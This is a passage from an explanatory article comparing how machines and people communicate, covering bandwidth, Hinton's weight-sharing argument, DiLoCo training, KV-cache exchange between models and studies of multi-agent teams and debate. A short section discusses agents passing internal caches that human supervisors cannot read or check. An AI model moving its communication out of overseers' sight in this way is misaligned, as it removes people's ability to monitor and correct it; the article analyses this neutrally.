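|---|---|---|
| NVLink, between chips in one server | 3,600 billion bits a second | About 1 microsecond |
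| Network port, between servers in one data centre | 400 billion bits a second | A few microseconds |
| A pair of optical fibres 5,000 km long | About 20,000 billion bits a second, shared by many users | At least 25 milliseconds |

Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips each doubled the NVLink bandwidth of the previous generation. People take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to a light, and in that time a message can cross a data centre many thousands of times. Distance reduces this advantage, because light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes at least 100 milliseconds to travel halfway round the world.

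Computers usually store a character of English as 8 bits, so 400 characters a second takes up 3,200 bits a second of raw bandwidth. The network port could carry 125 million such streams. The delay in a conversation between agents comes almost entirely from the models, so a faster network would make no noticeable difference. A message of 1,000 tokens takes ten seconds to write at 100 tokens a second, then crosses the data centre in a few millionths of a second.

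Text uses so little bandwidth because the model reduces a huge calculation to a choice of one token at a time. If it has a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each choice can carry at most 17 bits. Internally, a model might represent the same token as a list of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, and recalculate that list in dozens of layers. Chips that share the work of running one model exchange numbers like these, which is why they need such fast links. Agents could in principle exchange internal states too, but most communicate in text.

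OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations suggests that agents may send even text at far below full speed. If all 10,000 agents were active for the full 88 hours, each sent about three messages an hour, for a total of 2.7 million. At an assumed 500 words per message, that averages about 2 bits a second per agent, which is slower than an ordinary typist. The agents evidently spent most of their time working rather than communicating.

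### Inside a brain and inside a supercomputer

The comparison is different for communication inside a single system. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit used in the Graph500 ranking. A graph here is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. The test starts at one point, visits all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every point it can. Following an edge often means sending a message, because the next point is stored on a different processor. The score therefore depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

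A brain can't run this test, but AI Impacts treats each neuron as a point and each synapse as an edge. A signal that crosses a synapse then counts as one traversed edge:

(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals a second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Most of the communication that matters takes place between neurons, not within them.
- A signal between neurons carries about as much information as one step in the test. The exact timing of a signal could carry more, but doubling the number of distinguishable times adds only one bit.
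- Neurons with many synapses fire about as often as neurons with few. Otherwise the average for neurons would be the wrong average for synapses.
- The shape of the graph makes little difference. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with several thousand connections each, while the largest test graphs have about 2 × 10¹² points with an average of 32. The test graphs are also random, which probably makes them harder to process than a brain with many local connections.

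In November 2014 the fastest computer on the list reached 2.4 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of the brain's range. In 2025 a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips took first place on the 31st list with 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, according to Nvidia, which made the chips and ran the test. That is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the high one. New lists appear regularly, so another machine may have overtaken it since.

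The cluster's graph had 35 trillion edges, and at the reported speed the cluster could follow all of them in less than a tenth of a second. But a brain has five to nine times as many synapses, so the test doesn't show that the cluster could handle a brain-sized graph as quickly. The chips alone could draw 5.7 million watts, nearly 300,000 times as much as a brain. However, computers can load any graph that fits in memory, while a brain can only send signals along the connections it has.

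The cost of this kind of communication has probably fallen more slowly than AI Impacts expected. It estimated that matching the brain cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour and guessed that this would drop below $100 within 7 to 14 years, with performance per dollar rising tenfold every four years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and performance scales in proportion to the number of chips, the 2025 cluster could match the brain for about $700 to $26,000 an hour. The cost would then have fallen only six- or sevenfold in about eleven years, though a machine built to break a record may not be the cheapest way to match the brain.

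A brain and a large supercomputer are therefore roughly comparable in internal communication, while agents exchange text tens or hundreds of times as fast as people talk. Step 3 holds for communication between the members of a group, but it isn't clearly true of communication within each member.

### Information the receiver can use

More bandwidth doesn't necessarily help a receiver, which may use only a small fraction of the data it gets. Each of the human eye's 6 million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits a second, and a typist copying a manuscript uses 10 of them.

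The same problem limits attempts to speed people up with brain implants. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow a connection to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone. The systems they review are slower. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another decodes speech at 62 words a minute, about 5 bits a second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

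Jiang is less categorical and accepts that an implant can help by bypassing damaged nerves, reducing errors and predicting the next word. But more electrodes also pick up more words that the person considered and rejected. Someone still has to choose which words to send, and that takes time however many electrodes there are.

A message can also be useful with few bits. Two engineers who have worked together for years can change a whole design by saying "use the old valve", because both know which valve it is, where it goes and what else depends on it. That sentence carries around 17 bits, at Shannon's average of about one bit per character. A newcomer might need several pages to learn the same thing. People with a lot of shared background can get more done per bit than agents that have to put everything in writing, which reduces the practical value of a 30-fold lead in speed.

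The receiver's reading speed sets another limit. One agent writing 100 tokens a second produces text about ten times as fast as a person can read it, so a human supervisor can't follow everything even one agent writes. The server in the earlier example could read the output of about 290 such agents. But if 10,000 agents each sent everything they wrote to all the others, each would receive a million tokens a second, about 35 times as much as that server can read. A large machine collective therefore has to choose which agents receive which information, as a human organisation does with its members, and that choice has drawbacks.

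## What can machines pass to one another that people cannot?

A computer can copy a model's weights, which hold everything it has learned, or merge the changes that several copies have made to their weights. People can't do either with their brains. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics after decades of work on neural networks, argues that this gives digital intelligence a huge advantage. Agents can also write to one another, as people do, but faster.

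### Hinton's argument

Engineers build digital chips so that the same program gives the same results on any of them. This takes energy and precise manufacturing, but it lets a model survive the loss of the machine it runs on. A brain learns to use the quirks of its own neurons, so its connection strengths would be useless in another brain. A teacher therefore has to pass on knowledge by producing sentences that a student learns to imitate. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

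Thousands of digital copies of the same model can study different datasets and then average the changes to their weights, so that each copy ends up with what all of them learned. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Hinton's estimates of the advantage vary. The abstract of a June 2025 lecture, in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, puts digital copies "millions of times" ahead of people at sharing information. A third-party summary of another talk, Stellar Moments' *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, explains such figures by comparing the roughly 100 bits in a sentence with the billion that two copies can share by averaging their weights, which is ten million times as many. In a more recent podcast interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he spoke of copies with a trillion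 connections exchanging about a trillion bits, which would make the ratio ten billion. The ratio grows with the size of the model because Hinton counts roughly one bit for each weight.

He has also compared the copies to a thousand students who each take a different university course. According to Stellar Moments' *hinton living with alien beings*, each student would know all thousand courses after a few years because they kept sharing weights.

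### Averaging gradients step by step

Training sums up how wrong a model's predictions are in a single number, the loss. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so training moves each weight the opposite way. With several copies, one round works as follows:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads its own data and computes a gradient from it.
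3. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every copy applies the same update, so all the copies are identical again.

For M copies with gradients g₁ to g_M, the update is:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a model has just two weights, its estimates of the price of an apple and the price of a pear, and both start at $1. One copy is trained on a receipt for an apple at $3, and another on a receipt for a pear at $5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each price is the estimate minus the true price. The first copy's gradient is (−2, 0), the second's is (0, −4), and the average is (−1, −2). With a learning rate of η = 0.5, both copies move to $1.50 for apples and $2 for pears. The first copy now has a better estimate for pears, although it was trained only on the apple receipt.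 After ten rounds with the same receipts, both copies estimate about $2.89 for apples and $4.77 for pears.

The averaged gradient is exactly what one copy would have computed from both receipts, so copies that average at every step act as a single learner that reads more data at once. This still makes training much faster. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so one server with eight H100 chips would need about 50 years to train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A thousand such servers could do it in about 18 days if they lost no time on communication.

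Adding copies doesn't remove the need for many rounds of training, because each round starts from the weights that the last one produced. Once the copies together process enough data to estimate the gradient accurately, doubling their number adds little to the progress from each round.

### Merging less often

Exchanging gradients after every step requires fast links. For a model with 70 billion weights, a 16-bit gradient takes up about 1.1 trillion bits, which is manageable inside a data centre but slow between distant ones. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a method from Google DeepMind that lets each copy train alone for many steps before it merges with the others. Each copy then reports how far its weights have moved since the last merge, and the average of these movements replaces the averaged gradient:

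Δ = average over all copies of (weights at the last merge − the copy's weights now)

Suppose the two copies in the fruit example train alone until each has learned its own price exactly. One has $3 for apples and still $1 for pears, and the other has $1 for apples and $5 for pears. Averaging their weights gives $2 and $3, which keeps half of what each copy learned. With a thousand copies, averaging would keep only a thousandth of a change that a single copy made. This is why Hinton's students would have to keep merging throughout their courses, not only at the end. DiLoCo helps by giving the merged update momentum, so that weights move further when successive rounds push them in the same direction.

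Google's latest version lets some copies fall behind or fail without stopping the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes tests with eight groups of chips, each training its own copy of the model. A central program merged the copies without waiting for every group. It merged one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so each weight was merged only once every 24 steps.

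The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training for a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% with standard training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed every 26 seconds. The new method kept the cluster doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for standard training. The real experiments are good evidence that copies can learn together with little communication, but they used only thousands of chips and models of up to 9 billion weights, so they are not yet good evidence for models with a trillion weights.

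### Why the copies have to stay close

Averaging two models' weights can destroy knowledge if the models store it differently. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of −2 and −3. But the average of the two sets is 0 and 0, so the averaged model always outputs 0. Two large networks that start from different random weights can have the same problem, even if they have the same architecture and give equally good answers. If their architectures differ, there may be no matching weights to average.

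Starting from the same weights avoids most of this, but copies that train alone for too long can still drift apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether methods for merging separately trained models could reduce this interference. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that copies don't need to match exactly after each merge. Its approximate method trained models about as well as DiLoCo when the disagreement between copies stayed low.

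Results also depend on how a system chooses which copies to merge. In one of the Google tests, the eight groups ran at different speeds. The model averaged 37.6% on vision tests when the central program waited for all eight groups before merging, but only 25.7% when it merged as soon as any one group had reported. A short extra wait let more groups join each merge and raised the score to 37.0% without leaving chips idle.

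### How much do the copies really share?

The largest ratios come from sending all of a model's weights. A trillion weights at 16 bits each total 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Sending them takes 16 seconds at 10¹² bits a second, which is within the range of links inside a data centre. It would take about 13,000 years at 39 bits a second, the highest estimate for human speech.

This comparison is fairest when the receiving machine has no model. A sixteen-second transfer then gives it a working copy of everything the original learned, including skills that nobody could put into words. Sotala contrasted this kind of copying with the two or three decades a person needs to become productive. But the comparison is too pessimistic about people, because a teacher doesn't have to transmit a whole brain. The student already has a language, knowledge of the world and years of experience, and needs only what is new.

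Copies that train together also have nearly everything in common. Suppose each round of training uses 4 million tokens of text, split among the copies. At about 4 bits a token, the text contains 16 million bits of information. Any copy could compute the averaged gradient from the full text, because all the copies have the same weights. The gradient therefore gives a copy no more information than the text would, even though it takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, a million times as many. A person could read 16 million bits aloud in about five days.

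Most of Hinton's advantage therefore disappears under the strict definition of information. But copies can pass on the results of studying as well as the material they studied, and this saves work. A copy that receives the gradient doesn't have to process the other copies' share of the text, whereas a person who listened for five days would still have to understand, practise and remember what they heard.

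Copies can also often send much smaller messages by leaving out the smallest changes, or by sending only whether each weight should go up or down. At one bit per weight, a trillion weights take a second to send instead of 16, and the time a person would need falls from 13,000 years to about 800. Such compression often works, which is further evidence that a gradient conveys less information than its raw size suggests.

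### What deployed agents share

Agents in everyday use generally don't learn from one another in this way. Developers average gradients while they train a model, including when many copies practise tasks through reinforcement learning. They usually then freeze the weights and run the same version for everyone. An agent that discovers a useful trick can write it down, but other agents have to find and read the note. The trick enters the weights only if the developers include a record of it in later training.

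A thousand agents running the same model therefore share everything it learned in training, along with its blind spots, but they exchange what they learn after deployment much as people do. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) both describe text as the only channel between agents in deployed systems. Hinton's argument explains how a single model can learn so much, but it doesn't yet show that deployed agents can pool new experience faster than text allows.

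### Passing internal states instead of text

Models can also exchange information without changing their weights. As a transformer, the usual type of language model, reads a text, each of its layers stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Together, these keys and values form the KV cache. To produce the next token, the model compares its current state with the stored keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. If one model passes its cache to another, the second can continue from the same point without reading the text.

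A cache is far larger than the text it represents. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, stores about 1.2 million bits for each token, while a token sent as text takes about 17. A cache of 1,000 tokens would still take only 3 milliseconds to cross a network port that carries 400 billion bits a second, far less time than an agent needs to write 1,000 tokens. Direct exchange can therefore use much of the bandwidth that text leaves idle.

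In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues connected pairs of different models. Both models read the same question, then a small neural network called the fuser translates the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's. A learned gate for each layer limits this to the layers that benefit. Only the fuser needs training. In one pairing, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write 80 tokens of advice, while fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds. Using fusion instead of text cut the total time from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds.

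*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that removes text from the agents' reasoning as well. Its agents all run the same model. At each step, an agent adjusts the model's final internal state to resemble normal input and feeds it back in, instead of turning it into a token. After up to 80 of these steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next one. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in a chain, and only the solver writes text.

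A 2026 successor tackles the case in which the receiver hasn't seen the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, first trained an adapter to turn the sender's cache into the one that the receiver would have built from the same text. They then trained it further to help the receiver answer correctly. The results of the three systems are:

| Study | Accuracy compared with text | Speed or cost compared with text | Compatible models |
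|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average | 2.5 times as fast on average | Different models, with a fuser trained for each pair |
| Zou and colleagues | 2.8% higher in a chain, 4.6% higher with specialists and a summariser | 4 to 4.3 times as fast | Copies of one model, with no extra training |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 to 22.4 points higher on the MATH-500 problems, but lower on most medical comparisons | Less computation in all six pairings of Qwen3 models | Different models, with an adapter trained for each pair |

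The accuracy figures for Chen and colleagues' method come from tests in which the receiver also saw the question. When only the sender saw it, their method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons.

### Does the receiver use the message?

The gains in speed are easier to explain than the gains in accuracy, because skipping the writing saves time even if the cache contains nothing that text would have lost. LatentMAS is four times as fast as teams of agents that write to one another, but such teams are slow. On the 2024 AIME problems, a chain of text-writing agents running Qwen3-8B took 2,808 seconds, LatentMAS took 688, and one model working alone took 421.

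Zou and colleagues calculate that one internal step can in theory be equivalent to 236 to 471 tokens of text, depending on the model. In practice, the benefit was much smaller. Accuracy peaked after 40 to 80 steps, then levelled off or fell. In the chain arrangement, their separate results for Qwen3 models show an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points over text, with small losses in 4 of 24 cases.

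About three-quarters of the accuracy gain in Cache-to-Cache didn't depend on a different model's knowledge. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the sender, average accuracy was 4.9 points higher than when they only trained the receiver on the same data. With a different model as the sender, it was 6.4 points higher.

Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they deleted parts of a cache that one copy of Qwen3-4B sent to another. When the receiver could see the question, it solved 88.3% of a set of school mathematics problems with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, compared with 91.7% with all 288. When it couldn't see the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups. Most of the cache mattered only when the receiver had no other source of information, so tests in which both models read the same question are a poor measure of how much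 a channel can convey.

In another of their tests, two agents each held one of the documents needed to answer a question, and a third had to combine them. In one pairing, the third agent gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time with caches and 24% with text. The text version forwarded the complete documents, so the caches' advantage can't have come from facts missing from the text. The adapter had been trained on this task, which may explain part of the difference.

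Other researchers have raised the same doubt more generally. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues that higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that a message conveyed anything specific to the problem. A better test is to swap in a message about a different problem and see whether the answers get worse. *Draft-KV* (2026) also tests whether accuracy depends on which cache the receiving model gets. A controlled study by Wenzel, cited in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, found that the internal channel matched text but never beat it. After reviewing 18 methods, *Beyond tokens* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't support a general advantage over text. The case for internal channels is strongest when the agents are compatible and writing or rereading text takes enough computation to justify the transfer.

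### Compatibility and readability

Text works between any two models that can read the same language, which is a large practical advantage. Copies of one model can pass caches directly if the software adjusts the positions of the tokens, as *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains, but different models need an adapter. Ten different models would need 90 adapters, one for each direction between each pair. If each were the size of a Cache-to-Cache fuser, 956 megabytes, together they would take up about 86 gigabytes. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced an adapter to 13 megabytes and reported that in early experiments it could be more accurate than the larger one. Someone still has to train each adapter. Chen and colleagues tested groups of no more than three agents.

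Caches also take up more memory than text, although compression can reduce their size. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the token positions. The retention tests suggest that dropping this many is safer when the receiver already has the original text.

People can't read a cache. When agents write to one another in text, a supervisor without time to read it all can still search it or check a sample. LatentMAS has a debug mode that converts internal states into text, but the text may not capture everything the next agent uses. *HyLaT* (2026) combines internal states with written text, so people can inspect part of the exchange. Tampering is also harder to spot, since an altered cache looks like any other list of numbers. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark that breaks if someone changes the cache on the way. The mark would reveal outside interference, but not whether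 the sending agent's original message was true.

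## When does a group of machines do better than one machine?

A group of machines can do better than a single machine in two ways. The machines can divide a job and work on the parts at the same time, or they can all attempt the same question and combine their answers. Fast links help with both, whether the machines exchange text or internal states. But dividing a job saves no time on steps that must be done in order, and combining answers helps little if every machine makes the same mistakes.

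### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes one machine ten hours, and two of those hours consist of steps that must happen in order. Any number of machines can share the other eight hours of work. With eight machines, the job takes 2 + 8/8 = 3 hours, and with 80 it takes 2.1 hours. It can never take less than two hours, so adding machines can't make it more than five times as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Sotala also cited. If machines can't divide a fraction s of the work, n machines need s of the original time for that part and (1 − s)/n for the rest, so:

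speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

As n grows, (1 − s)/n shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

| Sequential share of the job | 4 machines | 10 machines | 100 machines | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula assumes that coordination costs nothing, so it describes a group with perfect links. Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law adds a cost, k, for keeping each pair of machines in agreement:

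speed-up = n / (1 + s(n − 1) + k × n(n − 1))

If k is zero, this reduces to Amdahl's law. Suppose s is 5% and k is 0.001. The speed-up then peaks at about 9 with 31 machines and falls to 6.3 with 100, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of machines. If faster links cut k to 0.0001, 100 machines reach a speed-up of 14. Communication that took no time would raise that only to 17.

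Both formulas describe a job of fixed size. A group can also do a larger job in the same time, as John Gustafson pointed out in 1988. In the ten-hour example, 100 machines could spend two hours on the sequential steps and eight hours on the divisible work, completing 800 machine-hours of it instead of eight. One machine would need 802 hours for that, so the group is about 80 times as fast on the larger job. This can help a weather service make a more detailed forecast, but it doesn't help someone waiting for the next step of a long proof.

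### Teams of agents on programming projects

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete a programming project, such as a library of mathematical functions, that was divided into 20 subtasks. In the most divisible version, 18 subtasks were independent, and the maximum speed-up for five agents under the law is 3.6 times. In the mixed version, half the subtasks formed a chain, which lowers the maximum to 1.7. In the most sequential version, 16 subtasks depended on one another, which lowers it to 1.2.

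In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each subtask to an agent in advance. More divisible projects gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts. The median speed-up across all runs was 1.36. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams mostly stayed below the theoretical limit even on the most divisible projects, while the Claude teams didn't fall significantly short of it.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and talked to one another as they went. Their median speed-up was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent working alone.

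Many of the problems were consistency conflicts, which arise when members of a group act on different versions of the same information. Sometimes two agents edited a file at once, and one erased the other's changes without noticing. Agents also rewrote files that teammates had finished, or started subtasks before anyone had done the work they depended on. Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. Faster links alone wouldn't have prevented these problems, because the agents had no reliable way of agreeing on who should do what.

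Assigning work in advance makes a team more vulnerable to delays from stragglers, members that take much longer than the rest. In each round, the slowest agent took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than average when assignments were fixed, but only 1.42 seconds longer when agents could pick up any remaining work.

Teams also used a lot of tokens. On the most sequential projects, teams with assigned work used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed didn't.

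The comparison between the experiments favours assigned work, because Mieczkowski and colleagues already knew which subtasks depended on which and divided them up, so the team didn't have to. On a real project, someone has to work out those dependencies first.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked whether teams succeed more often, rather than whether they finish sooner. They first released the work in December 2025, and a later revision covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising the agents. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

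- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task in rounds until they settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its other agents can also message one another directly.

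Single agents and teams had the same tools, the same prompts and the same budget for reasoning. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative change | Worst kind of team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
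| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Centralised teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1%, and independent teams lowered it in planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change relative to the single agent was −0.3%.

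The agents' records show why finance and planning had such different results. When a team assesses a merger, one agent can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and runs short of budget before it gets deep into any of them. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents added messages but saved no work, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

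Equal budgets make the comparison fair to the single agent, but the experiment then tests only whether splitting a fixed amount of computation among several agents improves results. Connecting more machines usually adds computation as well. The budgets may also not have been equal in practice. Single agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid teams, even though the two succeeded about equally often overall, so the budget may not have included the messages between agents. If so, the teams used more computation and did no better.

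### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict success from the model's general capability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. Its R² was 0.373 on configurations they had held back from the fitting, so it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success. A simpler formula with only capability and the number of agents and tools reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination added very little.

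The formula was better at choosing a kind of team than at predicting its score. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out configurations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble predicting success rates on new benchmarks.

They also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room to improve and coordination still takes as much work. Results on software and planning tasks fit the rule, but decentralised teams still gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant once the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Such a threshold is plausible, but six benchmarks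 are too few to establish that it is 45%.

Most of this evidence comes from small teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave teams long series of coding, research and database tasks and let them store lessons. Larger teams weren't always better in the long run, and a smaller team could overtake a larger one if its memory made past lessons easier to reuse.

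### How errors spread between agents

One agent's mistake can carry over into another agent's work. If the first agent misreads a company's revenue, a second agent that uses that figure to calculate the profit margin will get it wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct. A third agent that compares the revenue and the margin may find them consistent and miss the error.

Kim and colleagues estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised teams and 4.4 times in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. The rate of forgetting something established earlier was 8.3% with an orchestrator and 24.1% in independent teams. More communication channels brought problems such as misunderstood messages and clashes over who should do what, at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8%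 in centralised ones.

The figure of 17.2 is Kim and colleagues' estimate of the extra work that errors cause, based on the text that the agents produced while working. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, centralised teams failed 53.7%, and independent teams failed 63.0%, or 1.18 times as many as single agents. Error growth didn't significantly predict success by itself once the formula included the other measures.

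The independent teams were an extreme case because nothing compared one agent's answer with another's. Even a simple vote can remove many errors, as it did in the million-step Tower of Hanoi. But a vote or an orchestrator can catch a mistake only if at least one member of the team doesn't make it.

### Effective team size

Statisticians have a formula for how much redundancy reduces the value of a group. Suppose N agents each estimate the same quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, so that ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the average combines N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divides the total by N²:

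variance of the average = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For M agents with unrelated errors, the variance of the average would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the number of independent agents that would be just as accurate:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty agents count as about 12 independent ones if their correlation, ρ, is 0.05, and as 1.7 if it is 0.57. As the number of agents grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so even a million agents count as fewer than 20 if ρ is 0.05.

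The same formula applies approximately to votes. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority is right about 87% of the time if their errors are unrelated, 76% if ρ is 0.05, and 61% if ρ is 0.57, which is one percentage point better than a single agent.

This limit applies when agents answer the same question, not when they divide a job. In the Pythagorean triples proof, identical programs worked on a million different cases, and their similarity was not a disadvantage.

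### Debate among copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured effective team size in groups of up to 30 agents. Each agent first answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice. The experiment compared three conditions:

- In debate, agents saw the answers and reasoning of the others.
- In self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a teammate.
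- In the noise condition, agents saw answers to unrelated questions.

The last two show how much of any improvement comes simply from having another look. For the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, the effective number of different answers among 30 agents was:

| Test | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 724 hard multiple-choice questions from academic subjects | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
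| 1,017 word problems with numerical answers | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

This measure is 1 if all the agents agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. When the agents debate, the fitted curves level off at about 1.2 on the two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the word problems as more agents join.

Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation change with team size by setting ρ = c × N^(−β). If β is 0, the correlation stays at c and the effective size has a ceiling of 1/c. On the word problems, debate gave a β close to 0 and a c of 0.57. Without debate, β was about 0.25, so the effective size had no ceiling, but doubling it would take roughly 16 times as many agents. Curves fitted to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for larger teams with an average error of 5.5%.

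The apparent advantage of self-correction on the word problems comes mostly from wrong answers. Agents that don't talk to one another produce many different wrong numbers, which raises the effective team size without adding evidence for the right answer. If the formula instead uses how correlated the agents are in whether they are right or wrong, 30 agents count as about 1.4 with self-correction and 1.1 with debate. Accuracy was also similar, at 28.2% with self-correction and 26.4% with debate, up from 10% before the agents revised their answers. The improvement therefore came from looking at the problem again rather than from what their teammates wrote.

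On the multiple-choice questions, the copies had little diversity for debate to remove. Their correlation on the academic questions was already about 0.97 before the debate began. Some of this correlation is harmless, because questions differ in difficulty and all the copies tend to get the easy ones right.

More communication made the agents more alike. In a simple model of the process, what matters is the number of teammates each agent hears from multiplied by the number of rounds:

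ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(teammates × rounds)

Here ρ₀ is the correlation before the debate, and α is the chance that an agent in the minority adopts the majority's answer after hearing it from one teammate. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and α is 5%, the correlation rises to 0.55 when the product is 2 and to 0.73 when it is 12. In experiments with ten agents on the word problems, the correlation rose from about 0.5 to between 0.66 and 0.69 over the same range. Faster links let each agent hear from more teammates in the same time, so in a debate of this kind the agents lose their independent opinions faster.

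The agents also learned from one another, since more of them switched from wrong answers to right ones than the other way round. But debate left more groups unanimously wrong, which no voting rule can correct. On the science questions, all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time after debate, 35% after self-correction and 11% after noise.

### Mixed models and larger models

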